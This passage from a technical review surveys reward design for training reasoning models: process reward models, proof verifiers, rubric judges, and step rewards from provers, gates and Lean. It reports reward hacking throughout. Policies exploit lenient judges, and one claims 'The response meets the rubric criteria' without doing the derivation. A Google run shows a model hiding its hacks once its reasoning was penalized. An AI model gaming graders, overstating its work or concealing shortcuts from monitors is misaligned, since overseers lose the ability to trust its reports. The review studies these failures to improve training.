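Tiwari and colleagues argue that PRMs respond to local features of a text but do not detect whether the solution as a whole is making progress. This fits the evidence better than their broader description of current PRMs as "fluency detectors", which is too harsh for the Qwen PRM, since it reacted strongly to changed numbers and usually to invented assumptions. The weakness may do little harm when a PRM is choosing among finished attempts, because those were all written to solve the problem, but a policy rewarded only for its step scores is not trained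 to solve it.

### Retraining the grader

Agrawal and colleagues tried to make a PRM less lenient by training it on comparisons. Their method, PRISM, shows the PRM two possible next steps after the same beginning, one correct and one incorrect, and minimizes

loss = −log σ(score of correct step − score of incorrect step)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Since only the difference matters, the PRM cannot do well by giving every step a high score.

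The method also needs incorrect steps that look plausible. PRM800K supplied about 26,000 pairs, and the researchers expanded these to about 220,000 by using later steps from the same solution as incorrect next steps. For example, the roots of a quadratic equation may be correct, but they do not follow directly from the first line of the solution. No one has to label these extra pairs, but a grader trained on them might penalize a policy that legitimately skips ahead.

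On PRMBench, PRISM reduced the share of wrong steps that the Qwen PRM accepted from 69.3% to 47.1%, but it raised the share of correct steps rejected from 4.3% to 12.7%. The researchers argue that this is a good trade, and support it with a theorem about picking one solution from many. Let p be the share of a policy's solutions that are right, and α the share of wrong solutions that the grader accepts. If the grader accepts every right solution and picks at random among those it accepts, the chance of picking a right one approaches

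p / (p + (1 − p)α)

as the number of solutions grows. With p = 20% and α = 50%, the limit is one in three, however many solutions the policy writes. If the grader instead rejects some right solutions but accepts no wrong ones, the chance approaches 100%.

The asymmetry is sharp only because each case assumes that the other kind of error never happens. If the grader in the example also rejects half of the right solutions, the limit falls from one in three to one in five. The limit depends on how much more often the grader accepts right solutions than wrong ones. PRISM still improves this ratio, at least for single steps. The original PRM was 1.4 times as likely to accept a correct step as a wrong one, and the retrained PRM was 1.9 times as likely. In reinforcement learning, though, wrongly rejecting a step can do more than slow the search, because the low score can make the model less likely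 to produce good reasoning.

In a small test, Agrawal and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with each version of the PRM, and the results were mixed. The policy trained with PRISM scored 42.5% on GSM8K, compared with 31.2% for the one trained with the original PRM, and 15.8% on 500 MATH problems, compared with 14.2%. It did slightly worse on two of the other four benchmarks, and neither policy solved any AIME problem. The test compared the policies only with each other, so it does not show whether training improved either one.

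Developers can also retrain a PRM on the edits that fooled it. Shihab and Afrin did this with edits found on half of their word problems, then repeated the search on the other half. The share of problems with a successful edit fell from 14.8% to between 3.7% and 7.4%, depending on the run, but the largest gain from an edit fell only from 0.333 to around 0.2. Retraining on randomly chosen edits worked at least as well as retraining on a set chosen for variety.

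All the edits used for retraining were one type of padding, so the experiment does not show that the PRM would resist a new type. Fixing most known weaknesses may also leave a severe one. In a simulation where Shihab and Afrin knew how severe every weakness was, fixing 96% of the categories still left one that was 62% as severe as the original worst. They did not run the more important test, which would be to train a policy with the repaired PRM.

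Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, changed what the grader estimates. The human labels in PRM800K stop at the first mistake, but reasoning models often notice a mistake and correct it. Their PRM therefore estimates two probabilities for each step: b, that it breaks reasoning that was valid until then, and c, that it repairs reasoning that was not. If v is the probability that the reasoning was valid before the step, the new probability is

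v × (1 − b) + (1 − v) × c

Suppose v is 0.9 and the next step contains an error, with b = 0.8 and c = 0.1. The score falls to 0.19. If the following step corrects the error, with b = 0.05 and c = 0.9, the score returns to 0.91. Because each score depends on the ones before it, the researchers could also train the PRM on solutions labeled only by whether the final answer was right. Policies trained with this PRM did 2.1% better on average than those trained with the Qwen PRM.

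This design gives credit for correcting a mistake, but it does not by itself prevent empty replies from scoring well. Every solution starts with a validity of 1, and a sentence that claims nothing neither introduces nor corrects an error, so the solution's score stays near 1. Training on final results could teach the PRM to give such replies lower scores, but only if the training data include solutions that never reach an answer.

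## Rubrics and AI judges for written solutions and proofs

A process reward model can give a polite phrase full marks because it scores each step before the rest of the solution exists. An AI judge that reads the finished text can notice that no solution follows. Proofs in ordinary prose need a judge that reads them in any case. If the task is to prove that a sequence is bounded, the question already states the conclusion, so any policy can end with it. The grade therefore has to depend on the argument, which a computer can check if the policy writes it in a formal language such as Lean.

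*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained on final answers often call a proof valid despite obvious logical flaws. The DeepSeek team therefore trained a model to judge proofs before training one to write them.

### Training a judge of proofs

The team calls its judge a verifier. The verifier reads a problem and a proof, lists the faults it finds, and uses a general marking guide to give the proof one of three scores.

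| Score | Description of the proof |
|---|---|
| 1 | Complete and rigorous, with every step justified |
| 0.5 | Sound overall, with minor errors or omitted details |
| 0 | Fatal logical errors or critical gaps |

The verifier works without a reference solution, since people can find faults in a proof without one and open problems have none to offer.

For training material, the team collected 17,503 problems that ask for proofs from the contest archives of Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote proofs and revised them over several rounds, and mathematicians scored a sample. The verifier then learned by reinforcement learning to predict their scores. If the experts gave a proof s and the verifier gave it s', and its reply had the right format, the reward was

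r = 1 − |s' − s|

This gives the verifier itself partial credit. Predicting 0.5 always earns at least 0.5, but the formula favours committing to the more likely score. If the verifier assigns a proof a 60% chance of a 1 and a 40% chance of a 0, predicting 1 earns 0.6 on average, while predicting 0.5 earns only 0.5. The predicted score therefore does not show how doubtful the case was.

A more serious problem is that the formula checks only the verifier's score. Suppose a proof has a gap in step three and the experts gave it 0.5. A verifier that misses the gap, reports a nonexistent error in step five and also gives 0.5 earns the full reward. Anyone who used its analysis to revise the proof would change a sound step and leave the gap.

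To prevent this, mathematicians also scored the verifier's analyses, asking whether the faults it listed existed and whether they justified the score. The team used these marks to train a second judge, the meta-verifier, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score m:

r = (1 − |s' − s|) × m

If the verifier invents a fault and the meta-verifier gives the analysis a 0, the verifier now earns no reward, even when its score for the proof is exactly right. On held-out proofs, the meta-verifier's average score for the analyses, m, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier predicted the experts' scores as accurately as before. Some of the rise in m may come from analyses that score well without being better, because the meta-verifier supplied both the reward and the measurement.

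### What the half mark buys

The team trained the proof-writing policy, which it calls the generator, with GRPO on the verifier's scores. Suppose the generator writes four proofs of a hard theorem, two with the right structure but some details missing and two that are hopeless. If only complete proofs scored above 0, all four would score 0 and the group would provide no training signal. With a score of 0.5 for incomplete proofs that have the right structure, the two partial proofs get an advantage of 1 and the others −1. If one of the partial proofs were complete instead, the scores would be 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, and the advantages 1.51, 0.30, −0.90 and −0.90, so training would reinforce the complete proof much more strongly than the partial one.

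The half mark has the usual drawback of partial credit. A generator that always produces nearly finished proofs averages 0.5, which is more than the 0.4 it would get by completing 40% of its proofs and failing outright on the rest.

How bad that would be depends on which proofs the verifier accepts as nearly finished. The marking guide gives 0.5 to a proof that omits details and 0 to one with a critical gap. If a proof skips its hardest step with a word such as "clearly", and the verifier mistakes this for an omitted detail, the proof gets 0.5 even though its main idea is missing.

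### Rewarding honest self-assessment

Shao and colleagues noticed that when they asked the generator to write a proof and review it in the same reply, it tended to declare the proof correct, even where the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore made the review part of the reward. After the proof, the generator writes an analysis in the verifier's format and gives its own work a score s'. If the proof's true score according to the verifier is s, and the analysis gets a score of m, the total is

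r = 0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s' − s|) × m

The table shows what this pays when an accurate analysis gets the full m of 1.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.38 to 0.50, depending on m |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The generator always earns a higher reward for admitting a fault in its proof than for denying it, and a higher one still for fixing it. This incentive is meant to teach the generator to find its own mistakes, so that it can revise a proof until none are left.

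The formula also gives a reward of 0.24 to a blank page with an honest review. In a group of four failed proofs where only one has an honest review, GRPO turns that 0.24 into an advantage of 1.73, the same as a complete proof would get among three failures under a binary reward. Training on such a group teaches the model to review its work honestly but teaches it no mathematics. A real attempt with an equally honest review gets at least 0.24, so the formula doesn't favor the blank page, but it doesn't discourage it on problems where every attempt fails.

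The extra term also doesn't discourage half-mark proofs. A generator that finishes a proof with probability q, otherwise fails, and scores its own work accurately earns 0.24 + 0.76q on average. One that always writes half-mark proofs and scores them accurately earns 0.62. The two rewards are equal at q = 50%, as they were without the self-assessment.

### Retraining the judge without people

As the generator improved, its mistakes became subtler and experts took longer to find them, so the team automated the labelling. The verifier examined each new proof many times. When an analysis reported a fault, the meta-verifier checked it several times, and the fault was confirmed only if a majority of those checks agreed. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score were confirmed, the proof got that score. If no reported fault was confirmed, it got a 1. The team discarded the remaining proofs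 or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labels completely, and its labels agreed well with expert judgement in spot checks.

Repeated checks help catch flaws that the verifier sometimes detects. If one check has a 10% chance of catching a flaw, eight independent checks all miss it 43% of the time, and 64 all miss it about 0.1% of the time. More checks don't help if the verifier never detects the flaw. The proof then gets a label of 1, and the next verifier learns from that label to accept the flaw.

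Human graders provide the strongest evidence that this did not go badly wrong. For the hardest contests, the model started from 64 proofs per problem, ran 64 analyses of each and revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds. Mathematicians then marked the highest-scoring proofs. They judged that the model had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and gave it 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. The team also reports a lead over GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 easier problems, but that is weaker evidence because the team's own verifier marked the proofs. None of these scores separates the effect of the half mark from the rest of the method.

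### A marking scheme for each problem

DeepSeek's verifier uses one guide for every problem, whereas Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *QED-Nano*, gave their judge a separate marking scheme for each. They wanted to know whether a model with 4 billion parameters could learn to write olympiad proofs, for which DeepSeek had used a model with 685 billion.

Gemini 3 Pro wrote seven-point grading schemes for a collection of about 5,000 problems. In one scheme, a solution earns 1 point for an inequality, 4 for showing that a sequence is bounded and 2 for showing that it is periodic. The scheme also lists claims that earn nothing without further argument, and caps certain proofs of boundedness at 5 points. These extra rules cover easy statements that a policy might make to pick up points. Without them, the judge would have to decide whether an unsupported claim counts.

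A finer marking scale distinguishes more kinds of failure, but it can also give incomplete work a higher reward. A policy that always stops at boundedness and gets 5 of the 7 points averages 0.71, compared with 0.5 for one that always gets DeepSeek's half mark.

The policy first imitated 7,500 proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2, including wrong ones, which the researchers kept because they might still teach it how to write a proof. It then trained with GRPO on 64 problems per step and 16 rollouts per problem, so the judge had to mark 1,024 proofs at every step. This required a fast judge, and the team chose GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, after finding that it marked almost as well as the 120-billion-parameter version. Qwen3 models of comparable size could not apply the marking schemes reliably.

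During reinforcement learning, the model's scores rose on two separate proof benchmarks as well as on the training problems, which suggests that it was learning more than how to score well with its judge. The finished model scored 40% on IMO-ProofBench and 45% on ProofBench. When it could work in rounds, summarizing its progress after each and using up to two million tokens per problem, it scored 57% and 63%. Part of that gain comes from training on such rounds.

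These scores reflect the combined effect of imitation, marking schemes and revision. They also provide little evidence on whether partial marks can help a policy start learning when it never succeeds, because Qu and colleagues removed the problems on which the original model never succeeded. They removed the easiest problems too, those on which the model already averaged 70% or more.

### How often judges accept a flawed proof

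All of these rewards depend on how well the judge spots flaws. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* with 888 proofs written by language models for university-level problems. Mathematicians marked each proof from beginning to end and separated easily repaired slips from errors that invalidate the argument. The table shows how well leading models of mid-2026 judged these proofs. The last column counts a rejection only if the judge's explanation also agrees with the mathematicians'.

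| Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Rejected for the right reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extra-high effort | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.2% | 38.7% | 32.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

Judges would make fewer mistakes on an ordinary sample, because the researchers picked proofs on which repeated AI checks had disagreed. But a model in training produces this kind of proof once it has learned to avoid the mistakes its judge catches. Most of the flawed proofs that the judges accepted had gaps in the reasoning or were incomplete. A reader who checks only whether each line looks plausible can miss these flaws.

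The last column supports DeepSeek's concern about invented faults. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the flawed proofs, but its explanation was wrong or incomplete for about a quarter of those it rejected. A reward based only on the verdict would have credited those rejections too.

GPT-OSS-120B's result raises doubts about QED-Nano's judge, which was the smaller version of the same model. QED-Nano's judge graded olympiad problems using a marking scheme, whereas the judges here had only the problem and the proof. Still, a judge that accepts more than 60% of difficult flawed proofs without a scheme depends heavily on having one that lists the right pitfalls.

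Kong and colleagues trained a better judge from a 35-billion-parameter model and tested each addition on 94 proofs that it had not seen.

| Version of the judge | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1% | 51.6% |
| Reward for the verdict only | 65.5% | 67.3% |
| Reward for the verdict and the reasons | 66.1% | 72.1% |
| More expert labels | 56.8% | 79.8% |
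| Repaired proofs added as valid examples | 81.4% | 77.0% |
| Accept only if all eight checks pass | 79.4% | 85.0% |

Rewarding the judge for good reasons also improved its verdicts here, whereas in DeepSeek's case it left them unchanged. Most of the extra expert labels were for flawed proofs, which made the judge too strict. To restore the balance, the team had models repair flawed proofs using the experts' suggestions and added about 1,200 successful repairs.

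The final addition is pessimistic verification, in which the judge checks a proof eight times and accepts it only if no check finds a serious fault. This raised the rejection rate for flawed proofs by 8 points and lowered the acceptance rate for valid ones by 2. If the eight checks made independent mistakes at the same rate on every proof, they would reject almost every flawed proof but accept only 19% of valid ones (0.814⁸). The checks evidently make mostly the same mistakes, which limits both how many valid proofs the rule wrongly rejects and how many more flawed ones it catches. The test set had only 94 proofs, so the 8-point gain represents at most about seven proofs.

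One false alarm is enough to reject a proof under this rule. DeepSeek's labelling procedure is also pessimistic, since it takes the lowest score, but the meta-verifier first confirms that the fault exists. Kong and colleagues used their rule to grade models, not to train a prover. As a training reward, it would replace half marks with the binary reward, which lacks signal on hard problems.

### Training against a weak judge

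Testing a judge on finished proofs cannot show how far a policy will drift towards the judge's errors during training. Mahmoud and colleagues tracked that drift, but on questions from medicine and science, not mathematics, each with its own rubric. Before training, the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 76% to 83% of rubric criteria, and the better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92%.

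Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the judge had newly credited and calculated

exploitation rate = (weight of new credits that all three panel members reject) / (weight of all new credits)

If the judge newly credits ten equally weighted criteria, and all three panel members reject four of them while only two members reject another two, the rate is 40%, because only unanimous rejections count. Requiring unanimity makes the measure conservative. Counting only new credits separates the effects of training from mistakes the judge already made about the original model.

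Under the weak judge, this rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. On science questions, it rose from 63% to 75% under the weak judge but stayed between 19% and 28% under the better one. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters did no better than the one with seven billion. Their rate on medical questions also began near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

The effect on quality showed up on HealthBench, a separate set of medical questions. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost 25% of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the better judge was still improving at its last checkpoint, where it scored 0.316. Training with the weak judge therefore improved the policy for the first 200 steps, but the judge's scores kept rising after that, so a trainer who watched only those scores would have had no reason to stop.

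The paper also looks for a warning signal that needs no stronger judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the signal is the difference between how likely it is to write those answers with the rubric and without it. This difference shrinks as the policy learns what rubrics typically ask for. Under the weak judge, it stopped shrinking partway through training, within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked. The signal tracked the panel's scores closely in all four main runs, but these experiments don't show that it would work for proofs.

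Of the 53,447 wrong credits in the study, 36% went to answers that met only part of a multi-part criterion, 35% to answers that implied something the criterion required them to state, and 29% to answers that were on topic but missed the precise point. The better judge gave about a seventh as many wrong credits as the weak one, but the three kinds of error occurred in nearly the same proportions.

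A judge could make similar mistakes in mathematics, for example by giving full credit for "proves that the sequence is bounded and periodic" to a solution that proves only boundedness. Separate criteria for the two properties, as in QED-Nano's example, would make this less likely. Neither the rates nor the ranking of judges carries over to proofs. GPT-OSS-120B was the strong judge here but was among the most lenient on advanced proofs.

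### Claiming to meet the rubric

A policy can also leave out content and claim that its answer includes it. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) saw this in *OPD Before RL*, which compares two ways to prepare a policy for training with rubrics on health and science questions. In the standard approach, the policy imitates finished answers by a larger model that has seen the rubric. In the researchers' alternative, on-policy distillation, the policy writes its own answers, and the larger model, again with the rubric, shows it how likely different continuations are at every token. Both policies then train with GRPO on an AI judge's rubric scores.

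After 600 training steps on science questions, the researchers searched the answers for references to the rubric and for favorable claims about the answer's own correctness, structure or length. They then had the same judge regrade the answers that contained such phrases, with an instruction not to give credit for claims alone.

| | Imitation first | On-policy distillation first |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with such phrases | 75.2% | 1.7% |
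| Average score before regrading | 0.830 | 0.894 |
| Average score after regrading | 0.404 | 0.889 |

Only the flagged answers could lose points, so in the first column they lost about 0.57 each on average. More than half of that policy's apparent success came from telling the judge that it had done the work.

One task asked for the derivation of a Boltzmann distribution, which gives the probabilities of a physical system's states, for particles that must keep a minimum distance from each other. The policy that had started with imitation described a derivation without carrying it out. It wrote that its answer was at least 7,000 words long and added, "The response meets the rubric criteria." The judge gave it a perfect score. The other policy wrote down the sum over permitted arrangements from which the probabilities follow, and scored 0.648. If both answers had been in the same GRPO group,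 training would have favoured the one without the derivation.

The habit probably began with the imitated answers, because the larger model had written them specifically to satisfy a rubric. Such phrases became more common during reinforcement learning, as one would expect if the judge rewarded them. Adding a single instruction was enough to keep the same judge from being misled, at least by phrases the researchers already knew to look for. A keyword search would miss the same claims in less recognizable words.

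The damage also looks smaller in the paper's final comparison, where GPT-4o-mini graded the answers and had to quote supporting text for each content criterion. On the same science benchmark, policies with three billion parameters scored 0.682 if they started with imitation and 0.735 if they started with distillation. With seven billion parameters, the scores were 0.815 and 0.829. These scores may come from other checkpoints. GPT-4o-mini was also the weak judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, so it may have accepted quotations that did not support the criteria.

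### Training pressure on the written reasoning

Training can also act directly on the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run that did this, separate from any production model (quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*). During the run, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run with the reasoning no longer visible, the model mentioned hacking about as often throughout. Google takes this as evidence that the direct pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions.

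## Step rewards tied to the final answer or to a proof checker

A policy that trains on a judge's scores learns to exploit the judge's mistakes. Trainers can limit this by tying step rewards to something harder to fake, as Cheng and colleagues did when they added correct answers for a tenth of their problems. Final answers are enough if the reward estimates how much a step contributes to success, but rewarding a step for being correct requires a checker that can read it.

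### Rewarding progress

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, rewarded each step of a mathematical solution for how much it changed the chance of reaching the right answer. They measured that chance with a separate policy, the prover, which finishes the solution many times from the same point. If Q(k) is the share of the prover's continuations that succeed after step k, then

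progress of step k = Q(k) − Q(k − 1)

Suppose the prover solves a problem 30% of the time from the start.

| Step | Prover's success rate afterwards | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Makes a useful substitution | 0.6 | +0.3 |
| Restates the question | 0.6 | 0 |
| Makes a sign error | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| Gives a wrong answer | 0 | −0.1 |

The progress values add up to the final result minus the prover's starting rate, here 0 − 0.3, however many steps the solution has, so padding does not increase the total. Rewarding the success rate itself would give 0.6 for restating the question. When Setlur and colleagues tried such a reward with strong provers, the trained policies only rephrased the question.

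The prover has to differ from the policy. If the policy were its own prover, with a success rate of V before a step and Q after it, the outcome reward plus a progress bonus of weight α would give the step an average credit of

Q + α(Q − V) = (1 + α)Q − αV

V is the same whichever step comes next, so it doesn't affect which step training favours. The bonus would make the update larger without adding any information.

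A very strong prover doesn't help either, because it succeeds after almost any step, good or bad. Suppose the policy succeeds 20% of the time after a good step and 5% after a bad one, and the prover is the same policy with K attempts, succeeding if at least one of them does. If the policy's success rate is p, the prover's is 1 − (1 − p)^K.

| Attempts (K) | After the good step | After the bad step | Difference in points |
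|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% | 15 |
| 4 | 59% | 19% | 40 |
| 32 | 99.9% | 81% | 19 |
| 128 | 100% | 99.9% | 0.1 |

Four attempts worked best when the researchers used progress to guide a search. In reinforcement learning, a two-billion-parameter model was the best prover for policies with two billion and nine billion parameters.

Running the prover at every step would be slow, so a learned model predicted the progress during training. Test accuracy on MATH was more than 7% higher than with outcome rewards alone. The policy also matched the accuracy of outcome-only training in about a sixth of the iterations, not counting the continuations needed to train the predictor. The policies explored better too. Combined with a search, they solved some problems in 16 or 32 attempts that the starting model had not solved in 256.

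Setlur and colleagues relate progress to potential-based shaping, with the prover's success rate as the potential. But shaping also credits a step with all later bonuses, which cancel out. Their method credits each step only with its own bonus, so the prover's strengths can influence what the policy learns. Suppose an algebraic approach raises the prover's success rate by 0.3 and gives the policy a 10% chance of success, while a geometric approach leaves the prover's rate unchanged and gives the policy a 15% chance. With α = 1, the algebraic approach gets 0.4 and the geometric one 0.15, although the geometric one works better for the policy. Their theorem therefore requires that the steps that help the prover not differ too much from those that help the policy.

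The predictor is another weak point. It stayed fixed during reinforcement learning, so a policy could learn to write steps whose progress it overestimates.

### A grader that keeps learning

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, update the grader throughout training. Their method, PRIME, needs only the policy's rollouts and their final results. It trains a second language model, π, and compares it with a frozen copy of the starting model, π_ref. The reward for a token is

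r = β log(π(token) / π_ref(token))

where both probabilities depend on the text so far and β is 0.05. A token earns a positive reward if the trained model considers it more likely than the frozen one does.

To train π, PRIME adds up a solution's token rewards, converts the sum into a predicted probability that the answer is right, and adjusts π to bring that prediction closer to the actual result. For example, a token that is twice as likely under π as under π_ref gets a reward of 0.05 × ln 2, or about 0.035. Forty such tokens, with the rest neutral, add up to 1.39, which converts to a probability of 80%. Each token's reward is its contribution to the prediction, so nobody has to label any steps. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which introduced this kind of grader, found that adding step-level training data brought no further improvement.

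The grader can still be wrong, and a frozen one becomes less reliable as the policy's solutions become less like those the grader was trained on. PRIME checks each new batch against the true results. If the policy finds a kind of wrong solution that scores well, those solutions become training examples that teach the grader to score that kind lower. Cui and colleagues tested how much this updating matters by comparing three graders.

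| Grader | Updated during training | Accuracy at telling right solutions from wrong | Policy's results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained beforehand on 500,000 extra examples | No | Starts high, then falls | Worst |
| Trained beforehand on the same examples | Yes | Rises | Better |
| Copy of the policy's starting model | Yes | Rises | Best |

At the start, the copy has not been trained to tell right solutions from wrong ones, and its first rewards are all zero. It still did best, which suggests that learning from the policy's own current solutions matters more than extensive earlier training on other models' solutions.

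After 240 steps, PRIME averaged 41.0% on seven mathematics and coding benchmarks, compared with 36.9% for training on outcomes alone. PRIME reached the same training reward in 40% of the steps, which made training about twice as fast overall despite each step taking 680 seconds instead of 531.

Cui and colleagues also tried subtracting the grader's running score from the final reward. This gives the same credit as potential-based shaping with the running score as the potential, so the best policy is guaranteed to stay the same. It did worse than using the token rewards directly, which has no such guarantee. The token rewards add the grader's overall score to the outcome reward, so a wrong solution that the grader scores too highly can receive extra reward until an update corrects the score.

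PRIME's baseline may leave another loophole, because it subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts from every token's reward. A similar per-step baseline led Cheng and colleagues' model to write one enormous step. If PRIME's average is −0.001 per token, 500 extra tokens with zero reward add 0.5 to the total, half the reward for a correct answer. The PRIME paper reports no such failure.

PRIME also does little to help a policy reach a first success. It drops problems on which the policy's accuracy is too low or too high, and a grader trained only on failures has no example of success. For code, its outcome reward is the pass rate, so it also has that reward's faults.

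### Rewarding reasoning only when the code works

A trainer can also ignore the grader whenever the result is wrong. *ReCode* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule, first called Posterior-GRPO and later Consistency-Gated GRPO. A program that passes every test earns 1 plus a score between 0 and 1 for the reasoning that came before it, while a program that fails any test earns neither. Every correctly formatted answer also earns a further point, which the table leaves out.

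| | Code passes every test | Code fails a test |
|---|---|---|
| Good reasoning, scored 0.9 | 1.9 | 0 (0.9 without the gate) |
| Poor reasoning, scored 0.2 | 1.2 | 0 (0.2 without the gate) |

The gate stops a policy from earning reward for impressive reasoning when its code is broken. Without it, the reasoning score rose to nearly 1 within 50 steps while performance on LiveCodeBench stagnated. Multiplying the reasoning score by the pass rate also gave worse results than the strict gate.

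But the gate also withholds credit from a sound plan whose code lacks a single import. If every program in a group fails, the group gives no signal, so the method cannot help with the problems where trainers most need partial credit. VeRPO also rewards full solutions separately, but it still gives failed programs credit for the tests they pass. The gated reward adds information only about programs that already work. If all four programs in a group pass, a binary reward scores them equally, while the gated reward gives the highest score to the one with the best reasoning.

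To train the grader, Fan and colleagues had a larger model write reasoning for each problem, then write an improved version and a subtly flawed one. The grader learned to prefer the improved version. On 219 human-checked pairs of sound and flawed reasoning, it picked the sound reasoning only 62.6% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Even so, a seven-billion-parameter policy trained with it averaged 58.5% on coding benchmarks, compared with 54.9% for one trained on outcomes alone. It also wrote 23.4% fewer tokens on LiveCodeBench.

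A weak grader does less harm when its scores count only for programs that pass, but it can still mislead training. If four programs all pass and their reasoning scores are 0.52, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50, GRPO's normalization gives the 0.02 difference as much influence as the difference between one success and three failures. High reasoning scores can also make up for lower accuracy. If a passing program earns 1 point plus its reasoning score, a policy that passes 60% of the time with perfect reasoning scores averages 1.2, while one that always passes with scores of 0.1 averages 1.1.

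The gate is also only as reliable as the tests. If a program passes them by cheating, the gate still opens, and reasoning that presents the program as an honest solution may score higher than reasoning that mentions the cheat. In the small training run in Google's Gemini 4 Argon report, penalizing a model's written reasoning made it mention its shortcuts less often, which suggests the risk is real. Fan and colleagues did not test for it.

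*H²R* (Tu, Li and Wen, 2026) compared similar gates on 46 mathematics problems, most of which require a proof. A correct solution earned 0.6 plus up to 0.4 for the quality of its reasoning.

| Reward for reasoning in wrong solutions | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Full (no gate) | 39.1% |
| Reduced (soft gate) | 41.3% |
| None (hard gate) | 45.7% |

The hard gate beat no gate by only three problems, but the direction matches Fan and colleagues' result. Without a gate, 34.2% of wrong solutions received high scores for reasoning. In this case, though, an AI judge with a human-written solution decided whether a proof was correct, so a policy that gets the judge to accept a wrong proof also passes the gate.

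Tu and colleagues restored some exploration without rewarding failed attempts. During training, they put solutions to easier parts of a problem into the prompt, which made the final part easy enough for the policy to solve. When tested without hints, the policy solved 39.1% of problems after training with hints written by another model, compared with 30.4% after training without hints. It solved 45.7% after training with human-written hints, which were also used in the comparison of gates.

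### Checking each step of a formal proof

Lean lets a trainer reward sound steps even in a failed proof, without a learned grader. A Lean proof is a sequence of tactics, commands that transform what remains to be proved. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) scores each tactic based on Lean's error messages. Every tactic after the first failure also counts as failed, because it builds on an invalid step.

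The trainer subtracts the group's success rate from each score and adds the result to the ordinary GRPO advantage, but only at the tactic's first token, which usually names the tactic and so determines the strategy. The table shows the resulting values for groups of four proofs.

| Tactic | Score | Total if one proof succeeds | Total if all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any tactic in a complete proof | 1 | 2.48 | – |
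| Before the first error in a failed proof | −0.05 | −0.88 | −0.05 |
| At or after the first error | −0.10 | −0.93 | −0.10 |

Ordinary GRPO gets no training signal when all four proofs fail, but this method still penalizes invalid tactics more than valid ones. When one proof succeeds, a tactic's validity matters much less than the final result.

Kim and Yun trained two provers with seven billion parameters, STP-Lean and a version of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5. The table shows the share of theorems each proved at least once in 64 attempts. MiniF2F contains competition problems, and ProofNet contains undergraduate mathematics.

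| Reward | STP-Lean, MiniF2F | STP-Lean, ProofNet | DeepSeek, MiniF2F | DeepSeek, ProofNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 56.7% | 19.1% | 57.2% | 17.7% |
| Outcome only | 57.9% | 19.0% | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Tactics only | 56.8% | 17.9% | 57.8% | 17.6% |
| Both | 59.2% | 19.0% | 57.8% | 18.5% |

The combined reward was at least as good as either reward alone in every column. But its largest lead over the outcome reward was 1.3 points, and repeated measurements typically varied by about half a point. The tactics-only reward also includes the outcome, since every tactic in a complete proof scores 1.

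Much of the gain may not come from Lean's information about individual steps. In another run with STP-Lean, Kim and Yun gave every tactic in a failed proof −0.10, whether or not Lean had accepted it, so the reward reflected only the final result, concentrated on the first token of each tactic. This version proved 58.7% of MiniF2F, which accounts for 0.8 of the 1.3 points gained over the outcome reward. On ProofNet the score fell to 18.1%, and it returned to 19.0% when the reward distinguished valid tactics from invalid ones. The step information seems to have helped, but only by 0.5 to 0.9 points in this comparison.

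### Valid steps that lead nowhere

Lean can check whether a tactic is sound, but not whether it is useful. A sound but useless tactic earns the same high score as the decisive one in a complete proof. In a failed proof, it gets half the penalty of a tactic that fails.

Kim and Yun give an example from the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad. The problem asks for all functions on the integers that satisfy f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a + b)). The trained model substituted nine pairs of small numbers for a and b, simplified the results, and then called a tactic for linear arithmetic that cannot handle an unknown function. That last tactic received the larger penalty. The substitutions had led the proof into a dead end, but they received the smaller penalty because they were valid.

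A policy could also avoid the larger penalty by writing only safe tactics and never attempting the difficult step. The outcome reward counteracts this if some proofs in the group succeed, but when all fail, the reward does not favour attempting the difficult step over writing safe tactics. Kim and Yun report that training on tactics alone stopped improving early, which fits this concern, but proof lengths stayed stable and they did not report such avoidance.

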